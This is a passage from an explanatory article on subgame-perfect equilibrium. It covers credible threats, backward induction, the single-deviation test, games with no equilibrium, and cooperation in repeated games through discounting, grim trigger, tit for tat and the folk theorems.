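# Subgame-perfect equilibrium in multi-agent planning: what it requires and where it stops helping

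## Games played in turns, and threats no one would carry out

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, a subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of plans for players who move in turn. Each plan must be a best reply to the others at the start of the game and from every later point that the players would all know they had reached, even a point that no one would reach by following the plans. The German economist Reinhard Selten introduced the concept in 1965 and shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics with John Nash and John Harsanyi. In the *Award ceremony speech*, Karl-Göran Mäler credited Selten with a way to exclude equilibria that rest on empty threats and promises.

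The players in games played in turns can be people, firms, governments or computer programs. Economists have used these games to study interest groups bidding for legislators' votes and firms racing to develop a technology.

### The entry game

One firm has a market to itself, and another is thinking of entering. If the second firm enters, the first can share the customers or fight a price war that costs both money. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, gives the same structure two other settings: a politician challenging a party leader, and an animal competing for a mate.

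Game theorists write such a situation as a sequential game, a tree of moves. To specify one, they list the players, every complete sequence of actions that could occur, the player who moves at each point, and each player's ranking of the complete sequences. Numbers express the ranking. These payoffs can stand for money or for anything else the player cares about. Here the entrant's payoff comes first in each pair:

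```
Entrant
 ├── Stay out ──────────────────── (0, 2)
 └── Enter ─── Incumbent
                ├── Accommodate ── (1, 1)
                └── Fight ──────── (−1, −1)
```

A history is the list of moves made so far. This game has five: the empty history at the start, (Stay out), (Enter), (Enter, Accommodate) and (Enter, Fight). The entrant chooses at the empty history, and the incumbent chooses after (Enter), having seen the entrant's move. The other three histories end the game. A game has perfect information when players move one at a time and always know every earlier move, as in chess.

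A strategy is a plan that specifies an action for every situation in which the player might have to move. The incumbent has two strategies, and "Fight" is short for "fight if the entrant comes in". The incumbent can hold that strategy without ever fighting if the entrant stays out.

Nash's own concept, which dates from 1950, is the usual starting point for predicting play. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. To find the Nash equilibria of the entry game, set each strategy of one firm against each strategy of the other:

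| | Accommodate | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Enter** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **Stay out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

"Enter, Accommodate" is a Nash equilibrium because the entrant would drop from 1 to 0 by staying out, and the incumbent would drop from 1 to −1 by fighting. "Stay out, Fight" is also a Nash equilibrium. If the incumbent would fight, the entrant gets 0 by staying out and −1 by entering, so it stays out. If the entrant stays out, the incumbent gets 2 whatever it plans to do about entry, so planning to fight does not reduce its payoff. The incumbent need not be certain to fight. If it would fight with probability *p*, the entrant's expected payoff from entering is (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*, so staying out is a best response whenever *p* is at least one half.

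Suppose the entrant comes in anyway. The incumbent gets 1 if it accommodates and −1 if it fights, so it accommodates. A credible threat is one that the player would want to carry out if the occasion arose, so the threat to fight is not credible. An entrant that can work this out will enter, and the equilibrium "Stay out, Fight" depends on the entrant not working it out.

Osborne explains that experience cannot justify the entrant's expectation of a fight, although game theorists often justify Nash equilibrium by arguing that people who have played a game many times come to hold correct expectations about each other. An entrant that always stays out never observes what the incumbent does after entry, so it has no experience to learn from. If entrants occasionally enter, by mistake or as an experiment, the incumbent does better each time by accommodating, so fighting cannot persist as a settled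 pattern.

All of this assumes that the incumbent is free to reconsider. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, point out that the table alone would be a reasonable model if the incumbent decided at the outset and could not change its decision after the entrant arrived. An incumbent that could bind itself in this way would do so, since the entrant would then stay out and leave it with 2 instead of 1. Economists call this a commitment, an early action that removes or changes some of a player's own later options. An announcement alone is not a commitment, because it does not change the payoffs after entry. To model a commitment, the analyst has to add a move to the top of the tree, which makes it a different game.

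### Subgames and the definition

Selten's remedy was to apply Nash's condition again to whatever part of the game remains. A subgame is the part of a game that follows a history everyone has observed and that forms a complete game by itself. It has to meet three conditions:

1. It begins at a single history, and the player who moves there knows that play has reached exactly that history.
2. It includes everything that can follow.
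3. It never separates histories that a player cannot tell apart. If a player who moves inside the subgame could confuse two histories, both of them belong to it.

With perfect information the conditions hold automatically, and every history at which someone must move begins a subgame. The entry game has two subgames, the whole game and the incumbent's decision after entry. If the incumbent had to set its prices without knowing whether the entrant had come in, its decision would no longer begin a subgame, because it could not tell (Enter) from (Stay out). The whole game would then be the only subgame, and "Stay out, Fight" would be subgame-perfect as well as a Nash equilibrium. Games with many hidden moves tend to have few subgames, so subgame perfection rules out few of their Nash equilibria.

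For the formal definition, let *s*\* be a set of strategies, one per player. Write *u*ᵢ(*s* | *h*) for the payoff that player *i* can expect when play starts from history *h* and everyone follows *s* from there on. Then *s*\* is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if

*u*ᵢ(*s*\* | *h*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ, *s*\*₋ᵢ | *h*)

for every history *h* that begins a subgame, every player *i* and every alternative strategy *r*ᵢ, where *s*\*₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except *i*. In words, *s*\* is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame.

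When *h* is the empty history, the inequality is Nash's original condition, so every subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. The converse is false. In the entry game, "Stay out, Fight" is a Nash equilibrium, but it fails the inequality when *h* is (Enter), because the incumbent gets −1 from fighting and 1 from accommodating. "Enter, Accommodate" gives 1 ≥ −1 for the incumbent after entry and 1 ≥ 0 for the entrant at the start. It is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

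The definition adds a requirement to Nash's only at off-path histories, those that would not occur if everyone followed their strategy. Osborne gives a short argument for this. Suppose your strategy is a best reply at the start, and play reaches a later history with everyone following their strategy. If a different continuation were better for you there, you could have planned from the start to make the same moves up to that point and the better ones after it. Your original strategy would then not have been a best reply.

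Subgame perfection rules out a threat only when carrying it out would leave the player strictly worse off. If the incumbent's payoff from a price war were 1 instead of −1, it would do equally well by fighting and by accommodating, and both Nash equilibria would be subgame-perfect.

### Why a plan covers histories it rules out

Under these definitions, a player who intends to leave the game immediately must still specify what they would do later if they had stayed. Osborne acknowledges that this is not what "strategy" means in ordinary speech. One of his examples, with players we can call Ana and Ben, shows why the definition requires it. Ana can stop immediately, which gives her 2 and Ben 0. If she continues, Ben can stop, which gives Ana 3 and him 1, or pass the move back to her. She then chooses between an outcome that gives her 1 and Ben 2 and one that gives them both 0.

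Ana's plan must include what she would do if Ben passed the move back to her, even if she intends to stop at her first move. She cannot tell whether stopping is wise without knowing what Ben would do if she continued, and his choice depends on her later move. If he passed, she would take 1 over 0. Ben would therefore get 2 by passing and 1 by stopping, so he would pass. Continuing is worth 1 to Ana and stopping is worth 2, so she stops.

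If only her last choice changes, so that she would pick (0, 0), Ben would stop rather than pass. Continuing would then be worth 3 to Ana, so she should continue. This version is also a Nash equilibrium, and it relies on Ana's threat to give up her own last unit of payoff to deprive Ben of his two. In both versions, her first move depends on an action she never takes.

These unused parts of a strategy can be read as a fallback in case the player makes a move she did not intend. They can also be read as other players' beliefs about her, so that Ana's last choice is what Ben expects her to do. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) point out in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium* that people do not normally choose what others believe about them, so the second reading makes it awkward to speak of a player choosing a strategy. In a game with three or more players, this reading also assumes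 that all the others hold the same belief about what a player would do after departing from her plan.

### Where the idea came from and what it is for

Histories of the subject usually begin with a 1913 paper on chess by the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Textbooks credit him with the theorem that either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. Many add that he proved it by backward induction, solving a finite game from its last moves to its first. Van Damme's long survey *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002) also traces the procedure to him.

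*Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (Schwalbe and Walker, 1997) includes a translation of Zermelo's paper and finds no backward induction in it. Zermelo mainly wanted to know how many moves a player in a winning position needs to finish the game. He answered that it never takes more moves than there are possible positions, because a player who wins after a position has repeated could have played the winning continuation the first time. Proof by backward induction seems to appear first in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book, and Harold Kuhn was the first to connect Zermelo with it, in 1953. In his Nobel lecture, *Multistage Game Models and Delay Supergames*, Selten (1994) cites those two works and a later paper of his own for the usual formal framework of game trees.

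Selten arrived at subgame perfection through laboratory work. In the early 1960s he ran experiments on an oligopoly, a market with a few competing sellers, in which demand responded slowly. He found the full game too hard to analyse, so he solved a simplified one. According to *Reinhard Selten*, his autobiographical note for the Nobel Foundation, he found one natural equilibrium among many and defined subgame perfection to describe what set it apart. He did not suspect that others would cite the 1965 paper almost exclusively for that definition.

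Subgame perfection is a test for agreements that nobody outside the game will enforce. If players can agree beforehand on a strategy for each, but no court or contract will hold them to it, the agreement has to be self-enforcing. It must at least be a Nash equilibrium, or someone would break it even while trusting everyone else to keep it. Van Damme adds that this trust must be reasonable. If the two firms agreed on "Stay out, Fight", the entrant would have no reason to stay out, because it could foresee that the incumbent would not fight if it entered.

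Van Damme treats subgame perfection as necessary for a self-enforcing agreement but shows by example that it is not sufficient. Selten had come to the same view early on. He first called his equilibria "perfect", but in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) he decided that the name was premature, renamed the old concept "subgame perfect" and proposed a stricter one.

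### The prisoner's dilemma

Cooperation poses the problem of self-enforcement in its plainest form. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran an experiment on the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, the year in which, according to the University of St Andrews, mathematicians first discussed the game. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and neither sees the other's choice before making their own:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
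|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Each player chooses without seeing the other's choice, so the only subgame is the whole game, and subgame perfection requires nothing beyond Nash equilibrium.

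Letting one player move first, with the other watching, does not produce cooperation. The second player would defect either way, getting 5 rather than 3 if the first cooperated and 1 rather than 0 if the first defected. The first player can therefore expect 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and defects. A player who promised to answer cooperation with cooperation would not want to keep the promise when the time came, so it fails for the same reason as the incumbent's threat to fight. Playing the game more than once changes the tree, because a new subgame begins after each round and what a player does in one round can affect how the other treats them in later ones.

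## Backward induction in finite games

Ana could not judge her first move until she had worked out Ben's reply, and his reply depended on her last move. Backward induction applies this reasoning to any game with perfect information and finitely many histories. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, write it as an algorithm:

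1. Find a history at which someone must move and every available action ends the game.
2. Choose an action that gives the player who moves there the highest payoff, and record it as part of that player's strategy.
3. Delete what follows that history and treat the history itself as an ending, with the payoffs that the chosen action gives to all the players.
4. Repeat until only the starting point is left.

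In the entry game, the incumbent would accommodate, so the history (Enter) becomes an ending worth (1, 1), and the entrant enters.

The procedure covers every history at which someone moves, so the recorded actions form a complete strategy for each player. Separate branches do not affect each other until they meet, so a computer can solve them in any order or at the same time. The practical limit is the number of histories, and chess has too many for anyone to run the procedure on the whole game.

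### The centipede game

McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, had pairs of people take turns at a growing pile of money. In the four-move version the pile starts at $0.50 and doubles whenever someone passes. A player who takes gets four fifths of the pile, the other player gets one fifth, and the game ends. If both pass throughout, the pile reaches $8.00 and the larger share goes to the player who moved first. With Ana moving first and her payoff written first:

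```
Ana ── pass ── Ben ── pass ── Ana ── pass ── Ben ── pass ── (6.40, 1.60)
 │              │              │              │
take           take           take           take
 │              │              │              │
(0.40, 0.10)   (0.20, 0.80)   (1.60, 0.40)   (0.80, 3.20)
```

Working from the last move to the first, each player compares taking now with what they would get by passing, given the choices already worked out:

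| Move | Player | Payoff from taking | Payoff from passing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ben | 3.20 | 1.60 | Take |
| 3 | Ana | 1.60 | 0.80 | Take |
| 2 | Ben | 0.80 | 0.40 | Take |
| 1 | Ana | 0.40 | 0.20 | Take |

Ana takes immediately and gets 40 cents, while Ben gets 10. If both had always passed, each would have received sixteen times as much.

Passing doubles the pile but gives the other player the first chance at the larger share. If the other player takes next, the one who passed gets half of what they could have taken. If the other player passes too, the amount on offer has quadrupled. Passing is therefore worthwhile only if the other player is likely to pass in turn. Ben has no reason to pass at the last move, so Ana has none at the third, and so on back to the start.

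The argument works only if each player is fairly sure of the other's later choices. If Ana thought there was more than a one-in-seven chance that Ben would pass at move 2, she would do better to pass at move 1 and take at move 3. Theorists dispute whether players can be that sure, and McKelvey and Palfrey found that people do not stop at the first move.

Play stops immediately in every Nash equilibrium of this game, so the outcome does not depend on ruling out empty threats. Osborne and Rubinstein show this for a centipede game with slightly different payoffs, and their argument carries over. If the players' plans led to someone taking at move 2, 3 or 4, the player who passed just before could get twice as much by taking first. If the plans led to passing throughout, Ben could get 3.20 instead of 1.60 by taking at the end. That leaves only plans in which Ana takes immediately. These Nash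 equilibria can differ in what the players would do at moves 3 and 4, and subgame perfection settles only that.

One can also reach the outcome by comparing complete plans and crossing out any plan that is never better than some other plan and sometimes worse. Ben's plan to pass twice is crossed out first, because taking at move 4 is at least as good against everything Ana might do. Ana's plan to pass twice is next, because once Ben's plan is gone, taking at move 3 is at least as good. Ben's plan to wait for move 4 follows, and then Ana's plan to wait for move 3. Van Damme reports that in almost every finite game with perfect information, some order of crossing out leaves only the backward induction outcome, and that no order removes it.

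### The single-deviation test

Backward induction compares only single actions, because when a player chooses at one history, her later choices are already fixed. Subgame perfection requires that no alternative strategy do better, including one that changes several actions together. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2015), in *Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?*, point out that a player might in principle gain nothing from any single change and still gain from several at once.

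In a finite game this cannot happen. If a player gains by changing an early action and a later one, either the later change already pays in the subgame where it occurs, or the player can drop it and keep the gain. This is the idea behind the single-deviation test. With *u*ᵢ(*s*\* | *h*) again standing for player *i*'s expected payoff from *h* onwards, a set of strategies *s*\* in a finite game with perfect information is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if

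*u*ᵢ(*s*\* | *h*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*\* | *h*, *a*)

for every history *h* at which someone moves, where *i* is the player who moves there, and for every action *a* available to that player. The right-hand side is the payoff from choosing *a* at *h* and then returning to the plan.

One direction is immediate. Changing one action is a way of changing a strategy, so it cannot pay in a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

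For the other direction, suppose that *s*\* passes the test and yet, in the subgame after some history *h*, Ana could do better than her part of *s*\* by switching to another strategy *r*. Because the game is finite, *r* differs from her plan at finitely many histories. Let *k* be one of these with no others after it. From *k* onwards, following *r* means changing one action and then returning to the plan, and by the test this is no better for her than following the plan. Restoring the planned action at *k* therefore leaves her payoff from *h* unchanged if play does not reach *k*, and at least as high if it does. The new strategy still beats the plan and differs from it at one history fewer. Repeating this step eventually removes every difference, so the plan would have to beat itself, which is a contradiction.

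At every history, backward induction picks an action that maximizes the right-hand side of the inequality. Its output therefore passes the test and is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. A finite set of actions contains a best one, so every finite game with perfect information has at least one such equilibrium.

Apt and Simon also prove the converse, that every subgame-perfect equilibrium is the output of some run of the procedure. At each history, the equilibrium action is a best one given what follows, so the procedure can choose it. Two runs can differ only where a player has more than one best action. If the player who moves at a history is never indifferent between two endings that can still follow, the procedure has only one possible output and the equilibrium is unique. The centipede game meets this condition.

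The proof depends on the alternative strategy having a last difference to remove. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger construct an endless game in which there is no last difference. Two players with identical payoffs take turns to stop or continue. Stopping at move *n* gives each of them 1/*n* if *n* is even and −1/*n* if *n* is odd, and if nobody ever stops, each gets 1. Suppose the first player, who has the odd moves, always continues, and the second always stops. The first player would get a negative payoff by stopping. If the second player continues once and then returns to the plan, the game ends two moves later and gives each player 1/(*n* + 2) instead of 1/*n*. Neither player gains from a single change, but the second would get 1 instead of 1/2 by continuing for ever.

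For one decision-maker, backward induction is dynamic programming, a standard method for planning a sequence of choices. Write *V*ᵢ(*h*) for the value of history *h* to player *i*. If *i* moves at *h*, then

*V*ᵢ(*h*) = maxₐ *V*ᵢ(*h*, *a*),

so a planner who knows the values one step ahead does not have to look any further. In the vocabulary of dynamic programming, a subgame-perfect equilibrium corresponds to an optimal policy, and a plan that passes the single-deviation test is "unimprovable". With several players, the planner has to carry a separate value for each of them up the tree. The values for those who are not moving depend on which action the mover selects, even if the mover has two that are equally good. A tie is harmless when one person is planning alone, but it can decide the result when others depend on the choice.

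### The ultimatum game and ties

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of some good and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Suppose there are 100 indivisible units and each player cares only about their own share.

The responder decides last and accepts any offer of one unit or more, because accepting is better than refusing. An offer of zero leaves the responder indifferent. If the responder would accept it, the proposer offers zero and keeps all 100 units. If the responder would refuse it, the proposer offers one unit and keeps 99. Osborne and Rubinstein show that these are the only two subgame-perfect equilibria in which nobody randomises.

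Any division can occur in a Nash equilibrium. For example, the proposer might offer 40 units because the responder plans to refuse anything less. But a responder who refused an offer of 30 would lose those 30 units, so the threat is not credible. Apt and Simon note that people in experiments often depart from both Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium.

The tie matters because the responder gets zero either way, but its choice determines whether the proposer gets 100 units or none. In chess, if one player is indifferent between two endings, the other is too, since both endings are wins for the same side or both are draws. Apt and Simon prove that when a finite game has this property, all its subgame-perfect equilibria give the same payoffs.

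### Simultaneous moves and repeated games

Catonini and Penta note that the algorithm is strictly defined only for games without such ties in which the players know each other's payoffs and see every move. Game theorists use the same reasoning more widely, including in games where players choose at the same time and then observe what everyone did. They treat the last stage as a separate game, find a Nash equilibrium of it, replace the stage with the equilibrium payoffs, and work back through the earlier stages in the same way. A finite stage always has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may randomise, so this method finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium in any finite game made up of such stages.

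Consider ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs added up. Each round has four possible outcomes, so the tenth round can follow any of 4⁹ = 262,144 histories. After each of them the players face a single prisoner's dilemma with nothing to come, and its only equilibrium is mutual defection. The tenth round therefore adds 1 to each player's total whatever has happened before. With this added, the ninth round becomes:

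| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
| **Defect** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

Adding the same amount to every cell does not change which action is better, so both players defect in the ninth round too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, both players defect in every round after every history. Each gets 10 in total, but would have got 30 if both had always cooperated. A promise to reward cooperation fails because the last round has only one equilibrium, so neither player has a reward to give or withhold there. *Generalized Backward Induction* (Kaminski, 2019) derives the general rule that if a finite game has exactly one equilibrium, any finite repetition of it has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which that equilibrium is played every round.

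When a stage has several equilibria, players can choose among them according to what happened earlier. Adding a third action, sabotage, to the prisoner's dilemma creates such a stage. If both players sabotage, each gets −2, and if only one does, each gets −3. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and mutual sabotage is now one too, because a player who expects the other to sabotage gets −2 by doing the same and −3 otherwise.

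Suppose the players meet twice. They plan to cooperate in the first round, then defect in the second if both cooperated and sabotage otherwise. Following the plan gives each player 3 + 1 = 4, while defecting in the first round gives 5 − 2 = 3. The punishment is credible because mutual sabotage is an equilibrium of the last round. Cooperation in the first round is therefore part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, even though the game has a known end.

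The number of equilibria can grow quickly. Kaminski considers a two-round game in which the players want to match each other's choice of left or right in each round. They can coordinate on either side after each of the four possible first-round outcomes, which gives sixteen ways to play the second round. Since they can also coordinate on either side in the first round, there are 32 subgame-perfect equilibria, or 243 if they can randomise.

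Textbooks recommended folding back whole stages long before anyone had proved in general that it works. Kaminski explains that a proof was needed because subgame perfection concerns subgames of the original game, whereas backward induction also involves finding equilibria of shortened games that are not part of the original. His decomposition theorem connects the two by replacing any subgame with the payoffs that a set of strategies produces there. The strategies are a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the whole game exactly when they are one both in the subgame and in the shortened game. A Nash equilibrium in the subgame is not enough, since it could rely on empty threats in smaller subgames.

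His generalised procedure works on the starting points of subgames and can remove any number of separate subgames at once. One of his examples is a race to 100. The first player names a number from 1 to 10, the players then take turns to raise it by 1 to 10, and whoever reaches 100 wins. There are 512 ways to arrive at the number 10 alone, so solving the tree one decision at a time is impractical. But all the subgames that start from the same number are alike, apart from whose turn it is. A player who faces a number from 90 to 99 can win immediately, so whoever names 89 can win, because the opponent must move into that range. The same reasoning applies to 78, 67 and so on down to 1, so the first player can win by starting with 1.

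The procedure also covers games with infinitely many actions or no last move. It finds every subgame-perfect equilibrium in which players don't randomise. It also finds those in which they do, if they mix among finitely many actions and only finitely often along any line of play. It is no use in a game with no smaller subgames, and little help in an endlessly repeated game, where solving what remains after the first round is as hard as solving the whole game.

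### Continuous choices

In a finite game, earlier players have a best action no matter how later players break ties. This can fail when players choose from a continuous range. In an example from van Damme, one player picks a number *x* between 0 and 1, and a second player sees it and picks *y* between 0 and 1. The first gets *xy* and the second gets (1 − *x*)*y*.

If *x* is below 1, the second player does best by choosing the largest possible *y*, which is 1, and the first player gets *x*. If *x* is exactly 1, the second player gets 0 whatever *y* is. If the second player would respond to *x* = 1 with *y* = 0.5, the first player would get 0.5 from choosing 1, but 0.9 from choosing 0.9 and 0.99 from choosing 0.99. The first player could always do better by choosing a number below 1 but closer to it, so would have no best choice. The same is true for every response below 1. The only subgame-perfect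 equilibrium therefore has the second player respond to *x* = 1 with *y* = 1, even though that player is indifferent between all responses.

Kaminski finds the same pattern in a standard model of legislation. Policies lie on a scale from 0 to 3. An agenda setter wants 0, a legislator wants 2, and the policy stays at 3 if the legislator rejects the proposal. The legislator accepts anything above 1, rejects anything below it, and is indifferent at exactly 1. If the legislator would reject 1, the agenda setter would want to propose the smallest number greater than 1, but no such number exists, so the procedure discards that way of breaking the tie. This leaves a single equilibrium, in which the agenda setter proposes 1 and the legislator accepts. By the same argument, the only equilibrium left in an ultimatum game over a perfectly divisible sum is the one in which the proposer takes everything.

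### Games with no subgame-perfect equilibrium

In those examples, one way of breaking the tie works. *The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Continuous Games with Almost Perfect Information* (Robson, Harris and Reny, 1995) begins with a simple, well-behaved game in which no way of breaking the tie works. According to *Dynamic games with (almost) perfect information* (He and Sun, 2020), that game has only two stages, with two players in each, and only one of the four players has a continuous choice.

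Harris (1990), in *The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Games with Simultaneous Moves*, had earlier worked out a three-stage example about a dog race. Two gamblers back different greyhounds. First, the gamblers contribute amounts *a* and *b* respectively, each between 0 and 1, to an injection that both dogs receive. The dogs then choose their finishing times. Each dog likes both winning and running slowly, and the injection changes how it weighs the two. Finally, two referees separately name a winner. Each prefers to name the faster dog and is indifferent if the dogs tie. A gambler gets 1 if both referees name the gambler's dog and −1 otherwise, minus the gambler's contribution.

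If the gamblers contribute anything at all, the dogs randomise over a continuous range of times, and the probability of a tie is zero. The referees then always agree, and each dog wins half the time. The gamblers' expected payoffs are −*a* and −*b*. Each would rather contribute less, so no positive contribution can be part of an equilibrium.

If the gamblers contribute nothing, both dogs finish in the same time. The referees are indifferent and cannot coordinate. If they name the first dog with probabilities *p* and *q*, the first gambler expects 2*pq* − 1 and the second expects 2(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) − 1. Either gambler could get a payoff as close to 0 as they liked by making a tiny contribution, so contributing nothing is a best reply for both only if neither expected payoff is negative. That requires *pq* ≥ 1/2 and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) ≥ 1/2. But if *pq* ≥ 1/2, then *p* and *q* are both at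 least 1/2, so (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) is at most 1/4. The two conditions cannot both hold, and the game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium, even with randomisation.

As long as the gamblers contribute something, both referees can use the dogs' random times as a shared signal to agree on a winner. With no contribution, the signal disappears. A coin toss that both referees see would replace it. They could name the first dog on heads and the second on tails. Each gambler's expected payoff would then be 0, and neither would gain by contributing. Robson and colleagues prove that public random signals of this kind restore the existence of a subgame-perfect equilibrium in a large class of games with continuous choices.

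He and Sun prove that, under mild conditions, equilibria exist without an added public signal if every stage where several players act includes a chance move and each possible outcome of that move has probability zero. *Subgame-perfect equilibrium in games with almost perfect information* (Barelli and Duggan, 2021) shows that adding a public signal to such games does not make any new equilibrium payoffs possible.

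When players move one at a time, a subgame-perfect equilibrium is guaranteed if payoffs vary continuously with their choices and there are no chance moves. Chance moves remove this guarantee. He and Sun describe a five-stage game by Luttmer and Mariotti in which players move in turn and no subgame-perfect equilibrium exists. Restricting players to a finite grid of choices always restores an equilibrium, but Harris shows that as the grid becomes finer, these equilibria can approach a pattern of play that the continuous game supports only with a public signal.

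## Cooperation and punishment when play has no fixed end

In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection in the last round leads, by backward induction, to mutual defection in every earlier round. If the players never know that a round is the last, backward induction has no final round to start from, and a player who defects now may get lower payoffs later as a result. Whether that loss outweighs the immediate gain depends on how much the player values future payoffs.

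### Discounting

The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value of a payoff next round relative to the same payoff now. A stream of payoffs *g*₁, *g*₂, *g*₃, … is worth *g*₁ + δ*g*₂ + δ²*g*₃ + …, so a payoff of *g* in every round is worth *g*/(1 − δ). Multiplying a total by 1 − δ turns it into an average per round. The continuation value is what a player expects from the next round onwards if everyone follows their strategy, so in each choice a player weighs a payoff now against δ times a continuation value.

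A low δ can reflect impatience or a high chance that the game will soon end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a race that lasts at least five rounds and then ends with probability 0.2 after each one. That makes δ equal to 0.8 and the expected length nine rounds. If the players are also impatient, δ is 0.8 multiplied by their discount factor.

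The single-deviation test also works in endless games if players discount future payoffs and the payoffs in each round stay within fixed limits. Suppose Ana could gain some amount by departing from her plan infinitely often. Her choices after round *T* change her total by at most a constant times δᵀ, which approaches zero as *T* grows. For a late enough *T*, she would keep at least half of the gain by departing only in the first *T* rounds and then returning to the plan. That leaves finitely many changes, which can be removed one at a time, as in the argument for finite games.

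Without discounting, a bad plan can pass the test even when there is only one player. Suppose that in each round Ana can either stop, which gives her 0, or continue, and that continuing for ever gives her 1. Her plan is to stop at every opportunity. If she continues once and then returns to the plan, she still gets 0, so the plan passes the test. She could get 1 by continuing for ever, but no finite number of changes to the plan gets her more than 0. Discounting prevents this problem because a reward that arrives only after infinitely many rounds would be worth nothing to her now.

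### Permanent retaliation

In a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. Game theorists call this strategy permanent retaliation, or the grim trigger.

While nobody has defected, a player who keeps cooperating gets 3/(1 − δ). One who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

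3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

Once someone has defected, each player expects the other to keep defecting whatever happens. Neither player gains by cooperating for a round, because that would lower their payoff in that round from 1 to 0 and change nothing later. Permanent retaliation is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium when δ is at least 1/2. Unlike the incumbent's threat of a price war, this punishment is an equilibrium of the remaining game.

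The same calculation works for other payoffs. If a defector gets *D* for one round and *P* in every round afterwards, while mutual cooperation gives each player *C* per round, the condition is δ ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *P*).

No subgame-perfect equilibrium has both players always cooperating when δ is below 1/2, because no punishment can hold a player below 1 per round. Less patient players can still take turns. Ana defects and Ben cooperates in odd rounds, they swap in even rounds, and if either player departs from this pattern, both defect forever. The player whose turn it is to cooperate gets 0 this round, 5 the next, and so on, for a discounted average of 5δ/(1 + δ). When δ is at least 1/4, this is at least the 1 per round that the player would get by defecting instead.

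Punishments can also be temporary. Suppose a defection leads to *k* rounds of mutual defection and then a return to cooperation. The defector gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in each punishment round. One round is never enough to deter defection, because a loss of 2 next round counts for less than a gain of 2 now. Two rounds are enough if δ + δ² ≥ 1, which requires δ to be at least about 0.62.

### Tit for tat

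A player using tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. This strategy is not subgame-perfect at any discount factor, although it won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980 and is often offered as a model of sensible reciprocity.

What happens next depends only on the last round, so there are four kinds of history to check. The table compares a player who follows tit for tat with one who makes a single departure and then returns to it, while the other follows it throughout:

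| Own last move, other's last move | Payoffs from following | Payoffs after one departure | Following is at least as good if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | δ ≥ 2/3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | δ ≤ 2/3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 0, 5, 0, 5, … | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | δ ≥ 1/4 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 5, 0, 5, … | δ ≤ 1/4 |

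No δ meets the conditions for both the cooperative path and play after mutual defection. On the cooperative path, δ has to be at least 2/3, or a player would rather defect and set off alternating defections. After mutual defection, δ has to be at most 1/4, because a more patient player would cooperate once, accept 0, and collect 5 in the next round.

Tit for tat is nevertheless a Nash equilibrium when δ is at least 2/3. Two players who both use it never reach a history of mutual defection, so Nash equilibrium does not require their play there to be optimal. In practice, one mistake can lead them to a history they would not otherwise reach.

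### The folk theorems

Repeated play supports far more than these few patterns. Game theorists knew this in the 1950s, before anyone had published a proof, so they called the result the folk theorem. That early version concerned Nash equilibria, which can rely on empty threats. In 1971 the economist James Friedman proved a version for subgame-perfect equilibrium. It covers any average payoffs that some pattern of play can produce and that give every player more than a Nash equilibrium of the single round does. If the players are patient enough, some subgame-perfect equilibrium yields those payoffs. The players follow the pattern until someone departs from it, and then play the single-round equilibrium for ever.

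The pattern need not be fair. Suppose Ana and Ben both cooperate in odd rounds, but in even rounds Ana defects while Ben cooperates. Ana averages 4 per round in the long run and Ben averages 1.5. If either departs from this pattern, both defect forever, and Ben gets 1 per round. Ben is most tempted to defect in odd rounds, but he keeps cooperating if δ is at least about 0.84. The pattern exploits Ben, but it is then an equilibrium, just as full cooperation is.

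Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, lowered the floor under these payoffs. Their floor is the minimax payoff, the lowest level to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma that is 1, the same as the payoff from mutual defection. In other games it can be much worse than any single-round equilibrium. One of their examples has these payoffs, with the two actions renamed:

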